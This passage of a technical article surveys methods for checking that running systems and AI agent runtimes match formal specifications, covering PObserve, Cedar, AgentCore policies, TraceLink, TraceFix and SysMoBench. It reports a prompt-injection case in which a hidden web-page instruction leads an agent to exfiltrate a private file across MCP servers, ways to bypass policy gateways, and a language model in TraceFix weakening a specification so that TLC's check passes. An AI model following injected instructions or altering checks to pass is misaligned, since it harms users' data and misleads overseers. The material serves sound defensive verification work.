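If the read had started at 12:00:01.100, before the write succeeded, version 6 would have been a correct answer.

The verdict depends on the servers' clocks because PObserve sorts events by timestamp. If server a's clock is slow, a write that finished during the read can appear to have finished before it, and the monitor raises a false alarm. If the clock is fast, a write that finished before the read can appear to have finished later, and the monitor accepts a stale read. The test driver for Microsoft's CCF avoided this because all its nodes shared one clock.

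The parser can fail too. If a developer renames the field `op` and the parser skips lines it can't read, the monitor receives no events and never reports a violation. An engineer should therefore also check that the number of parsed events is plausible, for the same reason that etcd's reviewers had to check the number of states TLC had explored.

### What a monitor leaves unchecked

PObserve does runtime verification, as the first section uses the term. According to P's documentation, engineers supply global invariants, and monitors check the logs for violations. This is narrower than Brooker and Desai's description, which sounds like trace validation. They write that PObserve checks whether logs "match behaviors allowed by the formal P specification of the system".

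Like the monitor for the approval gate, PObserve therefore misses wrong steps that violate none of the stated properties. For example, if a server in S3's index failed to copy an update to other servers, the monitor above would accept the log as long as every read returned the right version. Engineers can write more monitors, including one for the copying, but only for properties they think of.

In return, monitors are much easier to apply. The monitor above reads the log once and doesn't need to search for missing values or compose actions. An engineer can also check the same property with the model checker at design time and against the logs later. However, a monitor may miss a gap in the log. If the first line in the table were missing, `newest` would still be 6, and the stale read would pass.

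Amazon has published less evidence for PObserve than Microsoft has for CCF's trace validation. Brooker and Desai say that monitoring the implementation makes the investment in specifications much more valuable, but they don't report any bugs that PObserve found or name a service that uses it. They also don't connect PObserve with S3's change, which came three years before the tool.

Unlike CCF's validation, PObserve can check situations that occur only in production, but it reports a violation only after it has happened. Engineers can get more varied logs earlier by injecting faults such as failed servers or slow disks. Amazon.com ran 733 such experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024. According to Brooker and Desai, comparing the results of fault injection with a formal specification catches many more bugs than looking for errors in metrics and logs.

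### A hash table as a specification

*AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning*, from Amazon Science, describes a different method that AWS chose for ShardStore, the software that stores S3's data on disks. The engineers wrote a reference model of each important component, a much simpler program that should return the same results. ShardStore finds data with a log-structured merge-tree, a complicated structure that divides its contents between memory and disk. The tree's users see only a table in which they can look up a key, so an ordinary hash table can serve as its model.

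A test generates a random sequence of operations, applies each one to the real component and the model, and compares the results. If they differ, the tool shortens the sequence to find the operations that caused the difference. Purely random operations would rarely interfere with one another because they would mostly affect unrelated objects, so the generator favours operations that use the same parts of the storage. Separate checks cover crashes and the order in which threads run.

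These methods found 16 bugs. On average, a reference model was about 1% of the size of the component it described, and all the properties together made the code base about 14% larger. AWS runs the checks on hundreds of millions of scenarios before every deployment.

The models are in Rust, the same language as ShardStore, so developers can extend them when they add a feature. Specialists in formal verification wrote the first specifications, but ordinary developers had written 18% of the total by the time of the article. This helps against specification drift. If a developer changes what an operation returns and forgets to update the model, the tests should fail before the change reaches customers. They won't detect a new operation that is missing from the model, because they never use it.

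### Cedar's rules

For Cedar, AWS went further and proved theorems about the model. Cedar is an open-source language for authorization, the decision whether someone may do something. The following policy resembles one of AWS's examples for agents, with a shortened gateway name. It lets support staff make refunds of less than $500:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
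  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
) when {
  context.input.amount < 500 &&
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support"
};
```

An application that needs a decision sends Cedar a request with a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context with further data. Cedar allows the request if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does, and otherwise denies it.

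Cedar ignores a policy whose evaluation causes an error, which can be dangerous for a `forbid` policy. If its author misspells `amount` and the evaluation fails, a `permit` policy may allow the request that the author wanted to block. Cedar therefore has a validator, which checks policies in advance against a schema, a list of the actions and data that can occur. If the validator accepts a policy and the request fits the schema, evaluation should never cause a type error.

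### Proofs about one program, tests of another

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain how they made sure that the language follows these rules. They wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which one can also write proofs and have a computer check them. It replaced an earlier model in a similar language, Dafny. The production code is a separate program in Rust, several times longer because it includes optimizations and helpful error messages:

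| Component | Lean model (lines) | Lean proofs (lines) | Rust production code (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |

In Lean, the central decision is about as short as the rule in English. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty then allow else deny
```

The team proved that a `forbid` policy always overrides any `permit` policy, that Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it, and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the result. The longest proof shows that the validator is sound, meaning that the policies it accepts cause no type errors. While working on the proofs, the team found four bugs in the validator. One kept it from ever finishing on certain inputs. Lean requires a proof that a recursive definition terminates, and the team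 found this bug while writing that proof.

These theorems hold for every possible input to the Lean program, but they don't cover the Rust program. To connect the two, the team uses differential testing, which runs both programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. A fuzzer spends six hours a day on each kind of test and in most cases generates millions of inputs, each consisting of policies, data and a request. If their outputs differ on an input, at least one of the programs is wrong.

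This works well because an authorization decision, like MongoDB's merge rules, is a function with clear inputs and outputs. The difficult part is generating useful inputs. If the fuzzer generated policies and data independently, most policies would refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise the error handling. The fuzzer therefore generates a schema first, then fits the data, policies and requests to it. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". An additional generator reduced this to 9.7%. The earlier generator could already reach every line of the code, so full line coverage was a poor sign of thorough testing.

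For parts without a Lean model, the team tests properties of the Rust code directly. To test the parser, for example, a program prints a generated policy as text, parses the text and checks that the result is the same policy. Together, the checks found 25 bugs:

| Check | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 4 |
| Comparison of Lean and Rust, authorizer | 6 |
| Comparison of Lean and Rust, validator | 4 |
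| Printing and parsing a policy | 6 |
| Formatting and parsing a policy | 2 |
| Soundness of the Rust validator | 3 |

In one disagreement, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in IP addresses and the model didn't. This can matter for access rules, because a program that reads 010 as octal treats 010.0.0.1 as 8.0.0.1, while one that reads it as decimal treats it as 10.0.0.1. In another, the model wrongly rejected the address `::`, which is valid. The Rust code and the model also measured string length differently, since length can be counted in bytes, code points or visible characters. The team decided that the string-length operation would confuse users and removed it before release.

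Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. The tests never triggered the endless loop in the validator because the inputs that cause it are extremely rare. They also missed parser bugs because the generators produced only well-formed policies. The most worrying example is an error in the Rust implementation of `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group. The proofs could not reveal it because they were about the Lean model, a separate program, and the fuzzer had not generated an input that exposed it. Proofs and differential testing complement each other, but both can miss a bug in the production code that only rare inputs trigger.

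The team considered two ways to close this gap. It could have compiled the Lean model into the production code, but the compiled code would have been hard to debug, and few developers know Lean. It could also have proved theorems about the Rust code directly, but the available tools supported too little of the language.

### A refund request in AgentCore

Cedar policies control agents' tool calls in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. The feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A server called the Gateway sits between the agent and its remote tools. If a developer attaches a set of policies, the Gateway blocks every call that the policies don't permit. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* says that Cedar's authorization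 engine evaluates each call. When the Gateway lists tools for the agent, it omits any that the policies would always deny.

Suppose a support employee asks an agent for a refund, and the model proposes calling `process_refund` with the amount 450. AWS's *Schema constraints* describes how the Gateway translates this call into a Cedar request. The principal is the employee, with tags such as the role, which comes from the employee's login token and which the model can't change. The action combines the names of the Gateway's target and the tool, the resource is the Gateway, and `context.input` contains the call's arguments, including the amount the model chose. The example policy allows this request. If an attacker manipulates the model into proposing a refund of 5,000, Cedar denies it.

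Brooker (2026) argues that such rules let a company work out how much an agent could refund without considering each new attack on the model. The rules don't make the agent correct, since a $50 refund to the wrong customer breaks no rule about amounts. In December 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, launched Greenlight, a service that blocks tool calls that break a company's rules. He argued at the launch that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 rounds leaves a success rate of about 35% (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). A rule check can improve this figure only by preventing errors that a rule forbids.

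### What the Lean model covers

The theorems about Cedar apply to only part of the path from a company's requirement to a refund:

| Step | Covered by the Lean model? |
|---|---|
| Someone expresses the requirement as a policy | no |
| AgentCore derives the schema from the tools' descriptions | no |
| Cedar parses the text of the policy | no |
| Cedar validates the policy against the schema | yes |
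| The Gateway turns the tool call into a Cedar request | no |
| Cedar allows or denies the request | yes |
| The Gateway forwards or blocks the call | no |

Even a simple requirement can change when someone writes it as a policy. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds "are limited to $500 or less", but the policy requires an amount below 500, so it would deny a refund of exactly $500. This error is on the safe side, but no theorem about Cedar could reveal it, because Cedar evaluates the policy exactly as written.

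AWS analyses policies for suspicious patterns by translating them into logical formulas. A solver then checks whether a policy allows everything or nothing, and whether policies conflict. A separate tool compares an old set of policies with a new one, which helps catch drift in the policies themselves. In AWS's example, a policy allows bulk discounts except on limited editions, and someone narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 units. The tool flags the new policy as more permissive, even though it has an extra condition, because it now allows a discount on 73 units of a limited edition. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) lists the ability to compare policies among NVIDIA's reasons for adopting Cedar in its agent software OpenShell.

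The solver still can't check whether a policy does what the company wanted. This gap matters in practice because AgentCore can write policies from English descriptions. *AutoCedar* (2026) tested a similar approach on 200 cases with a known correct policy. When a language model wrote the policy directly, the result was equivalent to the correct policy in 66% of cases. With feedback from Cedar's checking tools and a reviewed target, this rose to 89%.

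The translation from a tool call to a Cedar request can become wrong even if Cedar and the policies don't change. The schema records that an amount is a whole number but not its unit. Suppose a refund tool takes amounts in cents, and a policy keeps refunds under $500 by allowing amounts below 50,000. If the tool's developers switch to dollars, the type stays the same and the policy is still valid, but it now allows refunds of up to $49,999. Developers can also install their own code in the Gateway to change a request before Cedar evaluates it, as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains. An error in that code could give Cedar the wrong data.

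An engineer could test this part the way the Cedar team tests the evaluator. A script would send random tool calls through a test Gateway to stand-in tools that record what they receive. A small model would compute which calls should get through and with which arguments, and the script would compare its results with the tools' records. To catch the change from cents to dollars, the stand-in tool would also have to pay out pretend money in the same unit as the real one.

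The last step depends on configuration. The Gateway checks only calls that pass through it, so an agent with another route to the refund system can bypass the policies. AgentCore also has a `LOG_ONLY` mode, which lets developers see what a policy would decide before they enforce it. If someone forgets to switch modes, the log will contain correct denials, but the refunds will still go through.

### Approvals need a history

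Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so a plain Cedar policy can't require that someone approved a call earlier. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose policies can refer to earlier events. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, developers now write AgentCore policies in Dogwood, and existing Cedar policies remain valid.

AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example close to the approval gate from the first section. An agent may sell shares only if, within the past hour and in the same session, someone approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares. This catches an agent that changes the number after the approval. But one approval for 100 shares lets the agent sell 100 shares repeatedly for an hour, whereas the approval gate lets each call run only once. A developer could prevent repeat sales by adding a condition that counts earlier ones.

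Conditions about past events also weaken Cedar's assurance for Dogwood policies. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that an interpreter evaluates these conditions from recorded events and passes the results to Cedar in the context. Cedar's proved rules then apply to values that other code computed. AWS's solver can't analyse policies with these conditions. An engineer could model the approval rule in TLA+ and check it with TLC, but would then have to test whether the Dogwood policy agrees with the model.

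A specification can also miss bugs if it treats too much as a single atomic step. In an example that InfoQ takes from AWS, a policy limits transfers to $5,000 in total, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. If the policy adds up completed transfers, it allows all three, because none has finished when the Gateway checks the others. If it adds up requested transfers, it denies the third. A specification that treats each transfer as one indivisible step can't represent this difference, so checking it would miss the bug.

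Such limits apply only within a session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. An approval rule fails more safely, because a new session contains no approvals.

AgentCore guards against one kind of drift from the first section, in which a person approves a call under one set of rules and the runtime executes it under another. When a developer adds or changes a policy about past events, AgentCore ends all active sessions that depend on such policies. The next request in an old session fails, and the agent has to start again with an empty history, so it needs a new approval under the new rules. AWS describes ending sessions this way only for changes to these policies. If the developers of a tool change what its arguments mean, they have to invalidate old approvals themselves.

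## Generating code or agent prompts from a verified specification

In all the cases so far, people wrote the code and the specification separately and then had to compare them. If a tool generates the code from the specification, nobody can miscopy the design, and developers can regenerate the code whenever the design changes. The Cedar team considered and rejected this approach, but two research projects have tried it. PGo compiles a specification into a program, and TraceFix turns one into prompts for AI agents. In both projects, the running system could still diverge from the specification.

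### One source for the model and the program

PlusCal is a language that looks like ordinary program code and translates into TLA+. PGo takes a specification in an extended version, Modular PlusCal, and produces both a TLA+ specification for TLC to check and a program in Go. A step in such a specification can look like this:

```
readMsg:
  msg := network[self];
  if (msg.type = "A") { goto processA; }
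  else { goto processB; }
```

The label `readMsg` marks one atomic step. The process takes a message from the network, stores it in `msg` and chooses its next step.

PGo can compile the algorithm to Go, but not the network. The TLA+ version models the network as a queue, and reading from it removes the first message. In the Go program, handwritten library code reads from a real network connection, which may behave differently from the queue. Developers also have to write configuration code, and they may edit the generated program to make it faster. Nobody has proved PGo itself correct.

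*TraceLinking Implementations with Their Verified Designs* (Hackett and Beschastnikh, 2025) presents TraceLink, which validates traces of PGo-generated programs against the specifications PGo generated them from.

### How TraceLink generates the check

A program compiled by PGo executes each atomic step like a database transaction. It reads and writes values, then either commits the step or undoes it and tries again. All reads and writes go through one library, so TraceLink does its logging there, and developers don't have to choose what to log. The step above could produce this entry:

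```
"readMsg"      <- read(.pc)
[type |-> "B"] <- read(network, 1)
write(msg)     <- [type |-> "B"]
[type |-> "B"] <- read(msg)
write(.pc)     <- "processB"
commit()
```

Here `.pc` is the program counter, which holds the label of the process's next step. TraceLink translates each read into a condition (the variable must have this value) and each write into an update. For the network, it uses the specification's definition of the queue, so the message the program received must be the first in the queue. If the program undid the step, TraceLink still checks the reads but discards the writes. TLC then checks whether the specification allows the resulting step.

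TraceLink writes one formula for each pattern of log entry and keeps the values in a data file, because most entries differ only in their values. Writing a separate formula for every entry in a 30,000-entry log produced more than 500,000 lines of TLA+ and overloaded TLC's parser.

Because the log contains every read and write, TLC doesn't have to infer missing values. Cirstea and colleagues took two hours to set up trace validation by hand for one of the test systems, a lock service with an 80-line specification. TraceLink needs one extra command, which developers can rerun when the specification changes. Logging slowed the programs by a median of 23%.

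### The sidestep search

The order of events on different machines is still uncertain. TraceLink records vector clocks, as Kuppe did for EWD 998, but these don't fix the order of events that no message connects. In a talk on their work, Hackett and Beschastnikh explain what can go wrong with two processes, Alice and Bob, that share a counter `x`. It starts at 0, and they keep each other up to date by sending messages. Sorted by time, the log is:

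| Entry | Process | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | reads 0, writes 1 |
| 2 | Alice | sends `x` to Bob |
| 3 | Alice | reads 1, writes 2 |
| 4 | Bob | reads 2, writes 3 |
| 5 | Bob | receives Alice's message |

In this order, `x` always rises by one and the specification allows every step. But Bob read the value 2 before receiving anything from Alice. The vector clocks show no message linking entry 4 to Alice's entries, so entry 4 could equally have come first, when `x` was still 0.

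If TLC checks only one possible order, it may choose the one in the table and miss the problem. Checking every order takes too long. For a key-value store with three nodes, Hackett and Beschastnikh stopped one such check after 12 hours.

The sidestep search is a compromise in which TLC follows one order but, in each state, also tests the next event of every process that could act at that point according to its clock. In the initial state, TLC tests Bob's first event and reports an error because Bob read 2 while `x` was 0.

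Sidestep raised the average detection rate for known bugs only from 70% to 74%, since a wrong order usually leads to a contradiction later anyway. Its main benefit is shorter counterexamples, by 29% on average, because TLC stops closer to the cause. But the extra tests can slow TLC down. With five nodes and 26 processes, it took 730 seconds to find a bug with sidestep and 596 without.

### Nine bugs in the generated systems

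Hackett and Beschastnikh tested a simple queue, the lock service and a key-value store based on Raft. They found nine bugs that model checking and ordinary tests had missed:

| Kind | Bugs | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2 | The specification assumed an order between messages on different connections. It also assumed that a server can count messages still on their way to it. |
| Timeouts | 2 | Clients always noticed a timeout in the specification, and servers noticed either all of them or none. |
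| Failure detector | 1 | The specification assumed that nodes always know correctly which others have failed. |
| Client requests | 1 | The specification allowed only three sample requests. |
| Logging | 2 | TraceLink recorded some vector clocks wrongly. |
| Compiler | 1 | PGo's library implemented an operator wrongly. |

Six of the nine bugs were in the specifications. After Hackett and Beschastnikh corrected these bugs, TLC still found no violations, so the wrong assumptions hadn't hidden a fault in the design. But before the corrections, TLC had not explored some situations that occur in practice, such as two messages from different connections arriving in the opposite order.

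The compiler bug concerned `@@`, an operator that combines two functions. If both define a value for the same key, the result should keep the value on the left. PGo kept the one on the right. The following example, with values from a talk by Hackett and Beschastnikh, simplifies what happened. Suppose that a store holds `a = 1` and a client changes it to 2:

1. The specification's author wants the new value to replace the old one, but puts the arguments in the wrong order: `[a |-> 1] @@ [a |-> 2]`.
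2. TLC keeps the value on the left, so `a` stays 1 in the model. Model checking succeeds anyway, because the intended result seemed too obvious for anyone to state it as a property.
3. PGo keeps the value on the right, so the program stores 2. The client wanted this, and all the tests pass.
4. TraceLink logs that the program stored 2. The specification allows only 1, so TLC rejects the trace.

The two mistakes cancelled each other out in the program, but TLC had verified a system that behaved differently from the program. Correcting only the compiler would have broken the program.

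TraceLink can't detect problems that the specification leaves out. For example, if an operator sets a timeout far too short, the system may spend all its time recovering and never answer a request, but the trace still passes because the specification allows each recovery step.

### Where verified systems failed in 2017

An older study found a similar pattern in systems whose developers had proved theorems about the code itself. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16:

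| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. |
| Verification tools | 3 | If a signal interrupted IronFleet's verification framework, it could accept an incorrect program. |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. |

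Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the distributed protocols and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so the proofs were evidently worth the effort. The 16 bugs they did find came from wrong assumptions about the parts the proofs didn't cover, mostly in a few hundred lines of connecting code. They then built a testing toolkit for this code that can detect 13 of the 16.

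One bug in Verdi let a client put a line break into a key, and the server treated the text after it as a separate command. An agent runtime has similar code that extracts tool calls from a model's output. If engineers generated only the approval gate from its specification, a bug in this code could still pass the wrong arguments to the gate.

### From a protocol to prompts

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to teams of AI agents that work at the same time, exchange messages and share resources such as a build server. Such teams can deadlock, as the threads in MongoDB's server could.

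TraceFix starts with a description of the task. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, first lists the agents, the shared resources and the channels between agents, with the kinds of message that each channel may carry. Xia and colleagues call this list the topology. The model then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, and TLC checks that:

- no two agents hold the same lock,
- the agents never deadlock,
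- no agent still holds a lock when all have finished,
- no messages are left unread.

If a check fails, the model receives TLC's counterexample and revises the steps.

In one task, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor write a survey paper. In the first version, the analyst handled one request from each researcher and then stopped. TLC found a 97-step behaviour in which the reviewer sends a section back and its author asks the analyst for new figures. The analyst has already finished, so the author waits forever, the reviewer waits for the author, and the editor waits for the reviewer. The model changed the analyst's steps to keep it running until every researcher is done. After a similar repair to the reviewer's steps, TLC explored 7.7 million states and found no violation.

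Xia and colleagues tested TraceFix on 48 tasks, made up of 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty each. The protocols for 30 tasks passed TLC on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after at most four repairs. Designing a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average.

TraceFix then copies each agent's verified steps word for word into its system prompt and adds the channels and locks it may use. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any coordination step that isn't in the topology. Xia and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. With gpt-5-mini as the agents' model, each arrangement went through 432 simulated runs, some with injected faults:

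| Arrangement | Average share of objectives met | Runs with all objectives met | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompts without topology checks | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator that handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress. The mediator prevented the most deadlocks, but it couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, so it left some objectives unfinished in many runs.

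These figures don't show how much the verification itself helped, so Xia and colleagues also compared a protocol that had passed TLC with one that had failed on each of 15 tasks, using the same monitor for both. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with the failed protocols and 19 of 135 (14.1%) with the passing ones. The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. Both deadlock and livelock rates are higher than the 8.8% above, probably because the comparison could only include tasks whose protocol had failed TLC at some point.

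A flaw that TLC finds doesn't always cause a deadlock in practice. In one of these tasks, the protocol that failed TLC's check let a developer and a build agent wait for each other's locks. None of its nine runs ended in deadlock or livelock, but with two injected faults the agents met only 70.8% of their objectives. With the verified protocol, they met all of them.

### Why agents with a verified protocol still deadlock

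TLC verified the complete sequence of steps, but the monitor checks each operation on its own. Suppose the protocol tells two agents to lock the repository first and the build server second. Agent B gets the order wrong:

| Step | Operation | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A locks the repository | allows it |
| 2 | B locks the build server | allows it |
| 3 | A asks for the build server and waits | allows it |
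| 4 | B asks for the repository and waits | allows it |

Both agents may use both locks, so the monitor rejects nothing, and the agents wait forever. TLC's result was correct, but it applied only to agents that follow the steps. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% of deadlocks and livelocks to agents deviating from those steps.

The monitor rejects a message on a channel that doesn't exist, a message with the wrong label, and a request for a lock the agent isn't allowed to use. It can't detect that an agent has skipped a step or taken one too early. It also doesn't assess the content of messages, so a reviewer can accept a bad paper with a valid message.

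Xia and colleagues suggest giving the monitor a program counter for each agent, so that it can also enforce the order of steps. The monitor would then reject step 2 in the table. But it can only block operations, so it still couldn't make an agent send a message that others are waiting for.

TLC doesn't check for livelock, and by default it considers at most three unread messages per channel. When TLC ran out of time on some of the hardest tasks, the model sometimes simplified how agents retry failed work until the check finished. The simulated runs still included the retries, so the specification no longer described everything the agents had to do. This is the last kind of divergence described in the first section, in which someone changes a specification to make a check pass. In the comparison of 15 tasks, verification had mixed results for these protocols and made no difference for one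 task.

### What a compiler preserves and a prompt requests

TraceFix copies the verified steps into the prompt unchanged, so it can't make a translation error like PGo's. But how a language model carries them out can vary from run to run. A compiled program executes its steps in the given order every time, and if the compiler has a bug, developers can reproduce it, fix it once and recompile every affected program.

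The monitor's rejections give an idea of how often agents try something their own prompts don't permit. With gpt-5-mini, the monitor rejected 1,354 operations in 432 runs, about three per run. With the weaker gpt-5-nano, it rejected 2,350. Both are small models, and stronger ones would probably follow the steps more reliably. But a low error rate in tests doesn't guarantee that they always will, especially if an attacker can add instructions to the text the agent reads.

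Researchers can sometimes prove that a compiler preserves a program's meaning. *Mechanizing Choreographic Programs and Hoare Logic with State Transformers* (2026) considers a language in which one global program describes how all participants interact. A translation produces a local program for each participant. The paper proves that the local programs together can take the same steps as the global program and never deadlock.

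*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) applies a similar translation to language-model agents. The generated programs coordinate the agents, so freedom from deadlock doesn't depend on a model following a prompt. The paper doesn't formally treat model calls that never return, leaving that to future work. TraceFix's mediator was safe but inflexible, and this design may have the same weakness.

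Prompts may be good enough for dividing up work if an occasional deadlock only causes a delay. But they aren't suitable for enforcing permissions, which is the runtime's job (see the first section). *Agentao* (2026), which describes an agent runtime, makes the same distinction.

### Formal models of agent runtimes and protocols

Most agent runtimes are handwritten, so any formal model of them must be compared with the code separately. Researchers have begun to model the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The survey *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) described formal verification in this area as "largely open". Several models have appeared since then, but few researchers have compared them with running code.

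*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) models a task-delegating agent and defines 30 properties for it, but leaves deriving such models from code for future work. *µACP* (2026) defines a language for communication between agents. The researchers checked it with TLA+ and the proof assistant Coq, then evaluated it in simulations. *PerMIT* (2026) proves in Lean that attackers can't use an agent's stored memory to change its protected actions, but states that the proofs do not certify that the model matches a deployed runtime.

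OpenClaw, an agent runtime that people use through chat apps, has TLA+ models of its approvals, tool permissions and separation of sessions. According to OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)*, many of these models come with a deliberately faulty version in which the model checker TLC must find a counterexample. This guards against a check that passes without testing much, like the one at etcd, where TLC had explored only one state.

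The models are only weakly linked to OpenClaw's code. A script described by vignesh07 in *clawdbot-formal-models* extracts the names and groups of tools from the source code for comparison with the model. This could reveal that a tool is missing from a group, but not that the runtime skips an approval. The developer planned an automatic check that would fail if these lists differed. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the models and the code may diverge, and the code's automatic tests don't yet include the models. The documentation also says that the repository with the models is no longer publicly reachable, so outsiders can't repeat the checks.

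OpenClaw's *formal verification*, an earlier version of the same page, says that private conversations have separate sessions by default. The current version says that one owner's private conversations share a session by default, and that operators with several users should choose a stricter setting. Either the program changed or the earlier description was wrong. A successful TLC run can't determine which, but testing the real program with two users could.

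*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most extensive comparison with running code. The researchers modelled MCP and four other agent protocols in TLA+. Their tool, AgentThread, links each part of a model to its source sentence in the protocol's documentation. TLC searches for violations of security properties, and AgentThread replays each counterexample against the real libraries where possible. The researchers found 35 problems in the protocols, which they supported with 80 tests of real implementations, and another 30 that appeared only when they combined protocols.

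Zheng and colleagues distinguish between breaking a rule and ignoring a recommendation. For example, MCP requires servers to reject unauthorized requests but only recommends asking users for consent, so a runtime without an approval step can conform to MCP. *AgentRFC*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports a clear violation. MCP required servers to remove dangerous content from tool outputs, but the official library did not.

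Some failures involve no faulty component. Zheng and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent uses one MCP server to fetch a web page containing hidden instructions. The agent then reads a private file through a second server and sends the contents out through the first. Each call is valid, and no protocol makes any component responsible for preventing the combination. A model of a single server can't represent this attack, even if it matches the server's code perfectly.

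Replaying counterexamples shows that an implementation shares a particular weakness with the model. It gives little evidence about conformance elsewhere, because the tests follow only the behaviours in which TLC found a violation. *MCPGuard* (2026) looks for differences more directly by comparing MCP's official Python and TypeScript libraries with the protocol's written rules and data formats, then running a test for each suspected gap. This checks real code without a TLA+ model, but it can't show whether a library that follows all the rules would be safe.

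## AI systems that write and repair specifications

Aligning a specification with existing code took engineers at MongoDB and Microsoft two months or more. AI agents can now do much of this work. They read a system's source code, write a TLA+ specification of it, record traces and repair the specification until the traces match. Getting the code and specification to agree now takes little effort, but an agent that is free to change the specification can also do so by making the specification worse.

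### Eleven systems and four phases

Researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of etcd's Raft library. The result passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but it was the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper and had little to do with etcd's code. They describe this in *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (2026), a post on the blog of SIGOPS, a professional association for operating-systems research. They built a benchmark, SysMoBench, to distinguish a specification of a real system from a recited textbook protocol.

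*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses eleven systems of 175 to 5,360 lines of source code. Four are small components of an operating system, such as locks, four are distributed systems, including ZooKeeper's leader election and the Raft implementations of etcd and Redis, and three are programs that PGo generated. A language model receives the source code and a list of what to model and what to leave out. For a simple lock, it must model locking, unlocking and waiting, but not the debugging output.

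The benchmark then scores the specification automatically in four phases:

1. **Syntax:** a parser checks that the text is valid TLA+.
2. **Runtime:** TLC explores the specification, and the score is the share of actions that it can execute without errors.
3. **Conformance:** TLC compares the specification with traces of the real system.
4. **Invariants:** TLC checks properties that people wrote for the system, for example that two threads never hold the same lock.

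The generated specification may use different names from the traces and the invariants, so another language model matches the names. To test this step, the researchers made ten variants of two correct specifications, with different names and levels of detail. All the variants received full marks.

### Testing one step at a time

In the conformance phase, SysMoBench uses transition validation, which cuts each trace into windows, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. For every window, TLC starts in the first state and checks whether the specification's version of the action can lead to the second. Marić's check at the Internet Computer works in much the same way.

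Transition validation gives each action its own pass rate, so an engineer can see which part of the specification is wrong. It also continues after a mismatch, unlike the check of MongoDB's fuzzer trace, which stopped at one. However, like Marić's check, it accepts any recorded state as a starting point.

The SIGOPS blog post describes two further limits. The method can't assess code that didn't run while the researchers recorded the traces. For one lock, an action had no windows because nothing in the run had used it. The traces also simplify some data. If a trace records only the length of a log and the election term of its last entry, TLC can't fully check a step that depends on an entry in the middle.

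### Votes that the code overwrites

A specification of ZooKeeper by Claude Sonnet shows what transition validation can find. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by sending each other votes, and a server can change its vote in a later round. Each server keeps the votes it has received in a table with one row per sender, so a new vote overwrites the sender's old one. Claude's specification used a set instead and added every new vote to it:

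```
recvVotes' = recvVotes \cup {newVote}
```

Suppose server 2 first votes for itself and later for server 3. Server 1 receives both votes, and the window for the second one looks like this:

| | Votes stored by server 1 |
|---|---|
| Before, in the trace | server 2 votes for 2 |
| After, in the trace | server 2 votes for 3 |
| After, according to the specification | server 2 votes for 2, server 2 votes for 3 |

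The window fails because the last two rows differ. The mistake matters because a later vote-counting step could count server 2 for both candidates. According to the post, many formal-methods textbooks use this method of accumulating votes.

The same specification also ruled out steps that ZooKeeper takes in every election. Each message contains an election round number. If this number is higher than the server's own, the server raises its own number before processing the message. In the specification, a server could process a message only if the message's number was no higher than its own, so a server in round 1 could never react to a message from round 2.

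Transition validation exposed the stored votes only because the faulty action had a single possible result. If the specification had allowed a server either to keep the old vote or to overwrite it, every window would have passed, even though the specification still allowed double counting. Like other forms of trace validation, the method doesn't test whether the specification allows behavior it shouldn't.

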